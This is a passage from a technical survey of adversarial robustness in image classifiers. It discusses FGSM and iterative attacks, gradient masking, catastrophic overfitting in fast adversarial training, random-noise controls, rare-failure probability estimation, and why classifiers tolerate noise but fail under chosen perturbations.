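The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the least likely class, which an attacker can find without knowing the true label. Accuracy under attack was then between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because many steps produce more varied patterns that are harder to recognise. They recommended against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness, and suggested using the network's own prediction instead.

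Recognising patterns cannot be the whole explanation, because the network that Na and colleagues trained had seen only least-likely-class examples, yet it labelled 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean ones. They attribute the higher accuracy on FGSM images to the shape of the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, they found that the gradients at a clean image and at its FGSM version had a slightly negative correlation on average for budgets between about 1 and 3. A longer step in the original direction would then lower the loss, as in the overshoot described above.

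Overshooting would also explain why iteration removes the effect. BIM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it changes direction when the loss starts to fall along the old one. The evidence is modest, since the correlation is only slightly negative and is an average over 128 images that varied widely. Both causes may well have contributed to the effect in the network trained on FGSM.

### How training can weaken the attack

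*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why single-step training produces such curvature. Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss in the cube, but single-step training lowers the loss only at the point the attack reaches, and that point depends on the network. The network can therefore lower its training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no point in the cube has a high loss, or its loss can bend near each training image so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. In the second case, which the paper calls a degenerate minimum, the training loss is low because the attack has become weak.

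They tested this account on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the 2016 experiments, using 1,000 images. The single-step attack achieved on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one.

They also compared the directions of the single-step and iterative perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. If both perturbations changed every coordinate by the full ε, they would have agreed on the sign of about 56% and 51% of the coordinates, compared with 50% by chance. Even the ordinary network was therefore far from linear at this budget, and on the trained network the single-step direction was almost useless for predicting the iterative one.

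The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the attack's failure can't be explained by a very flat loss around each image, which would have left almost no gradient to follow. The trained network had steeper gradients that pointed in less useful directions. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to point towards nearby errors.

Tramèr and colleagues then moved adversarial images between networks to check that the attack itself had become weaker. Single-step examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while those made on the trained network gave it 31.1%. The trained network had an error rate of 36.3% on examples made on Inception v4 and 26.6% on examples made with its own gradients, so an attacker did better by using another network's gradients.

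### Taking a random step first

If the misleading curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that does this with a single gradient. It first changes every coordinate by α in a randomly chosen direction, then takes a gradient step of size ε − α from the new point, so the total stays within the budget. With α = ε/2 and ε = 16/256, they measured these error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images, aiming at the least likely class:

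| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 | Trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 mislabels 22.0% of clean images, so the ordinary single-step attack raised the error rate by fewer than five percentage points. With the random step, the attack raised it by nearly 43 points, even though it used half its allowed perturbation on a move that didn't depend on the network. The random step helped by changing where the attack computed the gradient.

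On this network, a random first step worked even better than a first step along the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This is not true of every network trained this way, since two gradient steps did better than a random step followed by a gradient step on Inception ResNet v2. The random step also helped against the ordinary network, so some misleading curvature exists near the data even without adversarial training.

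A small MNIST network trained on the same attack was still vulnerable to PGD. It correctly classified more than 90% of examples from the attack it was trained on, but only 18.0% of examples from 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the adversarial training examples from other networks, which stay fixed during training. The network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by bending its own loss around an image. On ImageNet, this raised the single-step attack's loss from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% or 18%, depending on the choice of fixed networks, so the gradients had become more informative. The networks also resisted attacks transferred from other networks much better, but iterative attacks with access to their gradients still succeeded about as often as before.

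### Catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training is slow because every batch needs several gradients. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to single-step training. According to Teymourian and colleagues, it found that FGSM training could work if each attack began from a random start, but it also identified a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and may exceed accuracy on clean images.

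In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a training term that favours gradients that point in the same direction throughout the permitted region. This penalises curvature directly but requires more computation. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) surveys the many later remedies, including better starting points for the attack and other penalties on the shape of the loss.

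Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and recorded the collapse in more detail. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every 100 batches. Between the last copy saved before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

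With still more frequent measurements, Pan found that the similarity began to decline 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. This order does not prove that curvature causes the collapse, but it is what one would expect if curvature does. If the gradients had become misleading only after the network lost its robustness, curvature could have been a side effect.

The same experiment shows how a badly tuned attack can hide the gap. Pan also tested the network with three PGD steps of 2/255, which cover only 6/255 of the 8/255 budget. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under this attack, while ten steps reduced it to almost nothing. Someone comparing FGSM with the three-step attack would have found both results reassuring.

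### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed, then tested it with FGSM at other budgets. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. Since every point within 2/255 is also within 6/255, the larger attack must have stepped over errors that the smaller one found. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with attacks of a fixed size. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder version in 2016, when they decided to vary ε. Running FGSM at several smaller budgets can therefore expose a failure that one run at the full budget misses.

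Other explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern, or trigger, instead of the picture. This resembles label leaking, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. The paper also links the disappearance of these features to a slower decline in robustness during multi-step training, so it does not explain why the collapse is so sudden.

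Pan examined the network's weights. He kept a running average of them during training, and the averaged network retained 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the current network's accuracy collapsed. He then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its value along this path, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so it did little to push the weights back. This fits the degenerate minimum well, because the robust and collapsed networks have nearly the same training loss and no barrier separates them here.

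One remedy based on these explanations is SORA, in which Teymourian and colleagues adjust the size of the training attack to the curvature. Let r be the slope along p after a step of size α, divided by the slope before it. On a linear loss, r is 1. The second-order expansion puts the peak of the loss at α/(1 − r). If a step of 8/255 halves the slope, the peak is at 16/255. If the same step flips the sign of the slope without changing its size, the peak was at 4/255 and the attack has overshot. Training already computes both gradients, so applying the estimate to the next batch adds almost no computation. SORA also draws the step for each coordinate at random between zero and the estimated best size.

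On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, while plain FGSM training kept 0.4% and a method with larger random starts kept 1.9%. Removing the random draws lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, but removing the curvature-based step size lowered it to 17.2%. The benefit on this dataset came mainly from avoiding overshoot, and much less from the random draws. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the largest permitted step, so the curvature-based adjustment rarely reduced it.

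The cosine similarity between the same two gradients can serve as an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's alignment measure began to fall at the same batch, so the newer measure's main advantage is that it requires negligible computation.

Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. Without resets, his training method, which already penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images, collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Pan calculates that so few runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing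 of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the reset by an epoch, and accuracy ended at 7.94%.

Resets don't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. They also depend on the held-out PGD test detecting the collapse. In one of Pan's runs it did not, and accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

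## Random noise as a test and as a control

When FGSM or BIM finds an error, the network may be fragile in the direction of that perturbation, or it may fail under almost any change of that size. Adding random noise of the same size to the same image can distinguish these possibilities, which the attacks alone can't do because they use only perturbations computed from the network.

### Three kinds of noise

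Gaussian noise adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the changes are smaller than σ in magnitude, but there is no upper limit. Uniform noise draws each change evenly from between −ε and +ε, so every point in the ℓ∞ cube is equally likely. Random-sign noise adds either +ε or −ε to each coordinate with equal probability, so it always lands on a corner of the cube. FGSM also lands on a corner if no coordinate has a zero gradient, so random-sign noise is its closest random counterpart.

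For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the noise must come from a ball of radius ε instead of a cube. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) gives a method for sampling uniformly from such a ball in d dimensions. The method draws d + 2 Gaussian numbers, divides them by the ℓ2 norm of all d + 2, keeps the first d and multiplies them by ε.

### A measurement, an attack and a control

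The simplest use of noise is to measure average-case robustness. For uniform noise, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the failure rate as the proportion of adversarial examples within the permitted region.

A tester can also use noise as an attack, adding new random samples to an input until the network makes a mistake. If each sample independently has a probability p of causing an error, N samples produce at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Gradient masking does not affect this attack because it uses no gradients, but the attack is weak because failed samples are not used to guide later ones.

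The same draws can give very different rates for these two uses. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, uniform noise changed a correct label in 2.36% of draws, but an attacker who kept the best of 100 draws would have succeeded on at least 10.18% of the images.

The third use of random noise is as a control for an attack. An attack perturbs the image in a chosen direction, while random noise of the same size has no chosen direction. If the network fails under both, it is sensitive to perturbations of that size in general, but if it fails only under the attack, the failure depends on the direction.

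In the linearised loss, FGSM makes every term g_i r_i positive by matching the sign of each r_i to that of g_i. Random noise removes this match, so each term is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the terms mostly cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that noise leaves the loss unchanged on average and often lowers it.

Random noise can serve as a control only if it is drawn without any knowledge of the network. *Network Moments* (2020) uses formulas for the mean and variance of a network's output to construct Gaussian distributions whose samples fool the network. Such noise is an attack, even though each sample is random.

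### Matching the size

For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the perturbations have these typical sizes before clipping to the pixel range:

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Random signs, ±ε | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Uniform, −ε to +ε | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Uniform, −1.73ε to +1.73ε | 0.054 | 1.74 |
| Gaussian, σ = ε | about 0.12 | 1.74 |

With random signs, every squared change is ε², so the length is ε√d = 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. Uniform noise has an average squared change of ε²/3, so its length is about 1.74/√3, or 1.0. Gaussian noise with σ = ε has the same average squared change as random signs, and with so many coordinates its length rarely differs from 1.74 by more than a few per cent.

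Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε has about the same L2 norm as an FGSM perturbation, but its largest coordinate is typically nearly four times ε. A single Gaussian draw exceeds 3.7σ in magnitude only about once in 4,600 draws, but the chance that at least one of 3,072 coordinates does is roughly even. About a third of all the coordinates exceed ε in magnitude. Only noise that sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε at random matches FGSM in both the L2 and L∞ norms.

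Matching ε alone can exaggerate the effect of direction. Uniform noise has only 58% of the ℓ2 length of an FGSM perturbation at the same ε, so the attack may do more damage partly because it is longer. Noise that is too large can hide the effect of direction. In Zhang and colleagues' test of uniform noise at 0.12, the label survived in fewer than half of the draws. That noise has an ℓ2 length of about 3.84, more than twice that of any perturbation in the 8/255 cube, so the result doesn't show that the network would fail under smaller random perturbations.

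Their result at 0.08 is more informative. This noise has a length of about 2.56, and the label stayed the same in 76.19% of draws. If the attack used the usual budget of 8/255, the noise was 47% longer than the longest perturbation available to the attacker, so greater length cannot explain the attack's success.

The length of the noise may also explain most of the apparent difference between types of noise. At the same nominal radius of 0.08, the label survived in 61.88% of draws with Gaussian noise and 60.98% with Laplace noise, which has more very small and very large changes. If the testers drew Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 and cut each change off at ±0.08, the standard deviation of each change would fall to about 0.057, almost exactly that of uniform noise with a radius of 0.1. The label survived in 61.65% of draws with that uniform noise, nearly the same as with Gaussian noise. The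 same cut-off would make Laplace noise very slightly longer than Gaussian noise, which is consistent with its slightly lower result. The cut-off is only an inference from these results, but it fits them closely.

The two tests should also cover the same images. Zhang and colleagues' noise scores exclude images that the network mislabelled before noise was added. This matters more for the network trained on PGD examples, because it labelled only 83.83% of clean images correctly. It scored 99.63% under uniform noise at 0.03 and 49.46% under 20 steps of PGD, an apparent gap of 50 points. Counting all images in both tests lowers the noise score to 83.5% and the gap to 34 points.

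### The first noise controls

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, included a noise control in the study that introduced adversarial examples. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes, while network C had the same design as A and learned from the other half. Szegedy and colleagues then searched for the smallest perturbation that made network A mislabel each test image, and gave the resulting images to all three networks. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for Gaussian noise equals σ. The error rates were:

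| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial for A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

At a size of 0.06, noise raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point. On 784 pixels, that size corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so the comparison matches the noise to the attack in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. This probably favours the noise, if anything, because the match does not limit how far the noise can change a single pixel. Szegedy and colleagues kept the adversarial images within the valid pixel range but do not report whether they clipped the noisy ones, though the gap in error rates is too large for clipping to matter much.

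The enlarged perturbations were computed for network A, but they raised the error rate of network C, which was trained on different images, to 43%. Noise of the same size raised it only to 2.7%. In a separate demonstration, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 1, about 17 times the size of the adversarial perturbations. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

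*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used noise as a control for adversarial training. Training on FGSM examples lowered a network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. The improvement might have come simply from training on more varied images, so Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images and tested them with FGSM. The error rate was 86.2% after training on random-sign noise and 90.4% after training on uniform noise.

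The random-sign result is the better control because this noise matches FGSM in both norms before clipping. Each figure comes from one network, so the difference between 86.2% and 89.4% may be due to chance, but both are clearly higher than 17.9%. The adversarially trained network also had an error rate of only 19.6% on FGSM examples made with an ordinarily trained network, so its resistance did not depend mainly on its own gradients being misleading. A later ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with random-sign noise also gained no resistance to FGSM.

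Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark repeats this control with a stronger attack. A ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise kept its label in 99.12% of draws at 0.03, almost as often as the network trained on PGD examples. Under 20 steps of PGD, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 0.05%, compared with 49.46% for the PGD-trained network.

### What equal size leaves uncontrolled

Two perturbations of equal size can differ in texture. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Gradual shading has a low frequency, and pixel-by-pixel speckle has a high one. Independent noise spreads its strength evenly over all frequencies, whereas an attack can concentrate on those the network responds to most. If an attack does more damage than noise of the same size, the reason may therefore be that the network is sensitive to a whole band of frequencies, and much of the damage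 would then not require an exact direction.

One way to check whether the texture of an attack's perturbation contributes to errors is to shift the perturbation sideways by several pixels, wrapping whatever leaves one edge of the image around to the other. The perturbation keeps the same values and frequencies but no longer lines up with the picture. If it still causes errors, its texture is probably part of the reason.

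Ford and colleagues found by accident that a change in the texture of noise can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. They tested an Inception v3 network, trained with Gaussian noise, on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with standard kinds of damage. The network labelled 57% of the images correctly when the noise was added in the computer's memory, but 10% when the same noisy images were loaded from the published JPEG files. It labelled one image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" afterwards.

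JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail, so the remaining noise is no longer independent from one pixel to the next. People can hardly see the change, and nobody chose it to fool the network. The network had learned to handle independent noise but failed when compression slightly changed the noise's texture.

The file format can also change the conclusion of an experiment. Averaged over five levels of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 67.5% and an ordinary Inception v3 scored 40.3% when the images were kept in memory. When the images were saved as JPEG files, the scores were 40.3% and 36.6%. Training on noise appears to add 27 points in the first test but fewer than four in the second. If a tester saves noisy images as JPEG files but keeps the attacked images in memory, the comparison mixes the effects of compression and of the perturbation's direction.

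Clipping random-sign noise to the valid pixel range changes its size as well as its texture. Almost every pixel in an MNIST image is close to 0 or 1, so clipping removes about half of the noise's changes because they would push a pixel out of range. At ε = 0.25, this reduces the noise's ℓ2 length from 7.0 to about 5. Clipping also shortens an FGSM perturbation, but by an amount that depends on its signs, so two perturbations that had the same length before clipping may not match afterwards. Testers should measure both after clipping.

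A fair control also needs a similar number of tries. FGSM tests one point, so one noise draw is a reasonable match. BIM with 20 steps evaluates 20 points, using the gradient at each to choose the next. Computing a gradient takes roughly as much computation as running the network two more times, so about 60 noise draws would match BIM's total. Keeping the worst of those draws controls for the number of tries, and any advantage BIM still has comes from using the gradient to choose its points.

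### How many draws are enough

Suppose that the network labels all N noisy copies of an image correctly. If its true error rate on such copies is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% confidence bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A thousand draws without an error bound the error rate at about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million error-free draws. The bound assumes independent draws and applies only to the type and size of noise tested.

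An error rate estimated from noise draws on one image applies only to that image. If a tester adds one noise draw to each of 10,000 images and sees no errors, the average error rate is below about 0.03%. A few of those images could still have a much higher rate, because one draw gives very little information about any single image.

Small samples also make thresholds unreliable. With 100 draws, an image passes Zhang and colleagues' 99% threshold if it fails at most once. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should not pass, but does about 40% of the time. The total over thousands of images can still be useful, but the result for a single image is largely due to chance when its true failure rate is near the threshold.

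### Estimating much smaller probabilities

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate far smaller probabilities in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* by dividing a rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, tracks how close each noisy copy is to an error using s, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is negative until the label changes.

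The method starts with 10,000 noisy copies of an image. Suppose the worst tenth have s above −4. The method discards the rest, duplicates the worst tenth until there are 10,000 copies again, and moves each one by many small random steps. It rejects any step that takes s below −4 or leaves the permitted region. The copies now resemble fresh noise draws with s above −4. The worst tenth of these might have s above −3, which becomes the next threshold.

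Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten. If 40% of the copies are errors after eight rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or four in a billion. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so an error a thousand times rarer takes three more rounds. The method needs no gradients, and when it reaches an error, it also produces examples of it.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already checked 500 statements about the network's behaviour and found that some permitted input violated 172 of them. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violation for eight of those 172. Splitting found violations for all of them, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly gave a probability of zero for the other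 328. The eight misses show that finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists, even with ten billion draws and only six inputs.

On image networks, plain sampling and splitting agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find. The largest of these networks had about two million parameters and classified CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Plain sampling took about an hour per estimate, and splitting took between five and fifteen minutes. Splitting needs enough random steps to spread the copies well through the remaining region, and it needed more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which has about a quarter as many coordinates. With too few steps, the copies stay too similar to their parents and the estimate can be wrong.

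Tit and colleagues developed a more efficient version in 2021. In each round, it replaces only the noisy copy furthest from an error, and it often keeps just two copies. It tests whether the failure probability is below a chosen limit, p. The number of network runs it needs grows with log(1/p), whereas plain sampling needs a number proportional to 1/p. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, they tested two ImageNet networks on 100 correctly labelled images each, averaging about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image. Plain sampling would have needed about 3 × 10¹⁵. Under uniform noise at ε = 0.02, ResNet-50 passed on 81% of its images and the smaller MobileNet on 71%. At ε = 0.06, they passed on 59% and 50%.

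They also compared the test with exact verification on networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. The limit on the probability of error was 10⁻⁵⁰, so even a probability this small did not rule out errors.

Later work has kept the same measure but estimated it differently or applied it elsewhere. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, by Tit, Furon and Rousset, estimates it using gradients, which earlier methods had treated as unavailable. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares four methods for language models on eight kinds of input. The best two used importance sampling, which draws promising inputs more often and then corrects for the resulting bias. Webb and colleagues had avoided this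 technique because it usually works poorly when inputs have many dimensions. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, still defines average-case robustness using Webb and colleagues' failure probability.

A classifier can have an extremely small probability of failing under random noise and still have errors that an attack finds easily. In one series of MNIST tests, Webb and colleagues stopped when the estimated failure probability fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and treated anything smaller as zero. By this standard, an ordinarily trained network was already robust at ε = 0.1 on most of the 50 images tested. But an MNIST image has 784 coordinates, and the probability that random noise matches the sign of a given FGSM perturbation in all of them is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. If every perturbation with those signs caused an error and no others did, FGSM would succeed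 at once, but the failure probability would still be treated as zero. Webb and colleagues accept this limit and say that the distance to the nearest error may matter more when someone is deliberately looking for one.

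## Why a classifier can tolerate noise and still fail under small chosen perturbations

Even a linear classifier is more vulnerable to attacks than to random noise, and simple algebra gives the size of the difference. The same result holds for a neural network to the extent that its decision boundary is flat near the input.

### The linear case

Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b, and labels an input correctly when the score is positive. A perturbation r changes the score by

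w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d.

As with FGSM, the best attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε makes every term equal to −ε|w_i|. The score therefore falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d| is the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

Random-sign noise makes each term +ε|w_i| or −ε|w_i| with equal probability, so the average change is zero. The average squared change is ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), because the signs are independent and so the products of different terms average to zero. The typical change is the square root of this, ε‖w‖₂.

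The attack therefore changes the score more than typical noise does, by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If every weight has the same size c, then ‖w‖₁ = dc and ‖w‖₂ = c√d, so the ratio is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

For example, suppose all 3,072 weights are +0.01 or −0.01 and an image has a score of 0.5. At ε = 8/255, the attack lowers the score by 0.96 and causes an error. Random signs typically change it by 0.017, about 1/29 of the change needed for an error. The attack can cause an error with ε just over 4/255, while random signs would need about 99/255 to cause one 1% of the time, even if pixel values could go outside their valid range.

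The ratio shrinks when most weights are zero or close to it. With 100 non-zero weights of equal size, it is √100 = 10. With a single non-zero weight it is 1, and random noise does as much damage as the attack half of the time. Weights drawn from a normal distribution give a ratio of about 44 on CIFAR-10, not far below the maximum. Small weights can also contribute a much larger share of the attack's effect than of the noise's. If 30 weights have size 1 and the other 3,042 have size 0.01, the small ones supply half of the attack's effect but only 1% of the noise's variance.

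With an ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change the score about √d times as much as random noise does, however the weights are distributed. The attacker moves straight towards the boundary and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. A random perturbation of the same length divides its squared length evenly, on average, among d perpendicular directions, and only one of them points at the boundary. It therefore changes the score by about ε‖w‖₂/√d. If only one weight is nonzero, the ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into that coordinate, which an ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

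This difference between norms probably explains why *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) assumes random weights when it derives the √d scaling for linear classifiers, since a few weights rarely dominate a random set. The paper also extends the result to boundaries approximately flat near the input.

### The √d law in measurements

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise is on the order of √d times the distance to the decision boundary, where d is the input dimension. They measured this robustness as the largest radius at which a random point on a sphere around the input changes the label with at most a chosen probability. For a probability of 1%, they proved that this radius is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary. In high dimensions it is about √d/2.33 times that distance, because 1%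 of draws from a normal distribution fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

They also measured both quantities for support vector machines, an older type of classifier that can have a flat, quadratic or cubic boundary. One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, and the other to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 1. The last two columns here follow from their figures and the number of pixel values:

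| Task and boundary | Distance to boundary | Noise radius | Ratio | √d/2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| Digits, cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| Photographs, linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| Photographs, quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
| Photographs, cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

The agreement is less exact than it looks, because a distance that rounds to 0.04 could give a ratio from 21 to 27. Still, the linear law fits the curved boundaries almost as well as the flat ones.

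The law gives the ratio of the two distances but does not explain why the boundary is so close. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with an invented task. Each image contains one bright line, either vertical or horizontal, and the background is very slightly brighter in images with a vertical line. A linear classifier can't recognise orientation, so it adds up all the pixels and relies on the difference in brightness. It makes no mistakes, but its boundary is only 0.1 from every image. In a four-pixel version, a quadratic classifier that compares orientations has its boundary 0.71 away. With 2,500 pixels, the linear classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long as the smallest perturbation that fools it. In this task, the boundary is close because the linear classifier relies on brightness, and it tolerates so much noise because the images have many pixels.

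### Searching in a random part of the space

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, connected random and worst-case noise through an intermediate case. They choose a subspace with m of the d dimensions and look for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation within it that changes the label. There are three cases:

- **Worst-case noise:** the subspace is the whole space, so m = d, and the shortest perturbation is the distance to the boundary.
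- **Random noise:** the subspace is one random line through the input, so m = 1.
- **Semi-random noise:** the subspace is random but has several dimensions, and the attacker may choose any perturbation inside it.

For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary.

Let D be the distance to a flat boundary and n the unit vector pointing straight at it. The best direction within the subspace is the projection of n onto it. If this projection has length p, the attacker must travel D/p to reach the boundary. For a given D, this distance depends only on p.

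Rotating the space changes no lengths, so projecting a fixed arrow onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random arrow onto the first m coordinates. The squares of a random arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The first m squares therefore add up to about m/d, so p is about √(m/d) and the required distance is about D√(d/m). For large m the sum stays close to its average, but for m = 1 it varies widely because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary.

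An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only √100 = 10 times the minimum. On CIFAR-10, 1% is about 31 dimensions. The component of n along one random direction is typically about 1/55, while the projection of n onto 31 perpendicular random directions has length √31/55, or about a tenth. If the nearest error is 0.2 away, the attacker needs a perturbation of length about 2, compared with about 11 along a random line.

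The factor of ten applies only to ℓ2 length. With an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker who can change only a random 1% of the coordinates can use about 1% of ‖w‖₁, and so needs 100 times the budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions by confining PGD to random m-dimensional subspaces. When success rate was plotted against ε√(m/d) for ℓ2 budgets and εm/d for ℓ∞ budgets, the curves for different values of m almost coincided, as the linear model predicts. This held for a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images and for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Success dropped substantially only when the attack could use fewer than about 10% of the dimensions.

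### How well networks follow the law

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest perturbation in random subspaces for four networks and divided it by the prediction, √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. LeNet is a small, early image network, while VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones. Each entry is an average over 1,000 images, and 1.00 means perfect agreement:

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
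|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The ratios for individual images varied more than the averages. At m/d = 1/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for the MNIST network but 0.06 and 0.08 for the ImageNet networks. Chance alone can produce most of the MNIST variation, because in a subspace of about eight dimensions even an exactly linear two-class classifier would give ratios that average about 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.33. With 31 dimensions, as on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier would average about 1.03, so the measured 1.10 suggests a small departure from flatness.

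The table has no results for pure random noise, because even in the smallest subspace the attacker can search several dimensions. Both distances also came from an attack, so each is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

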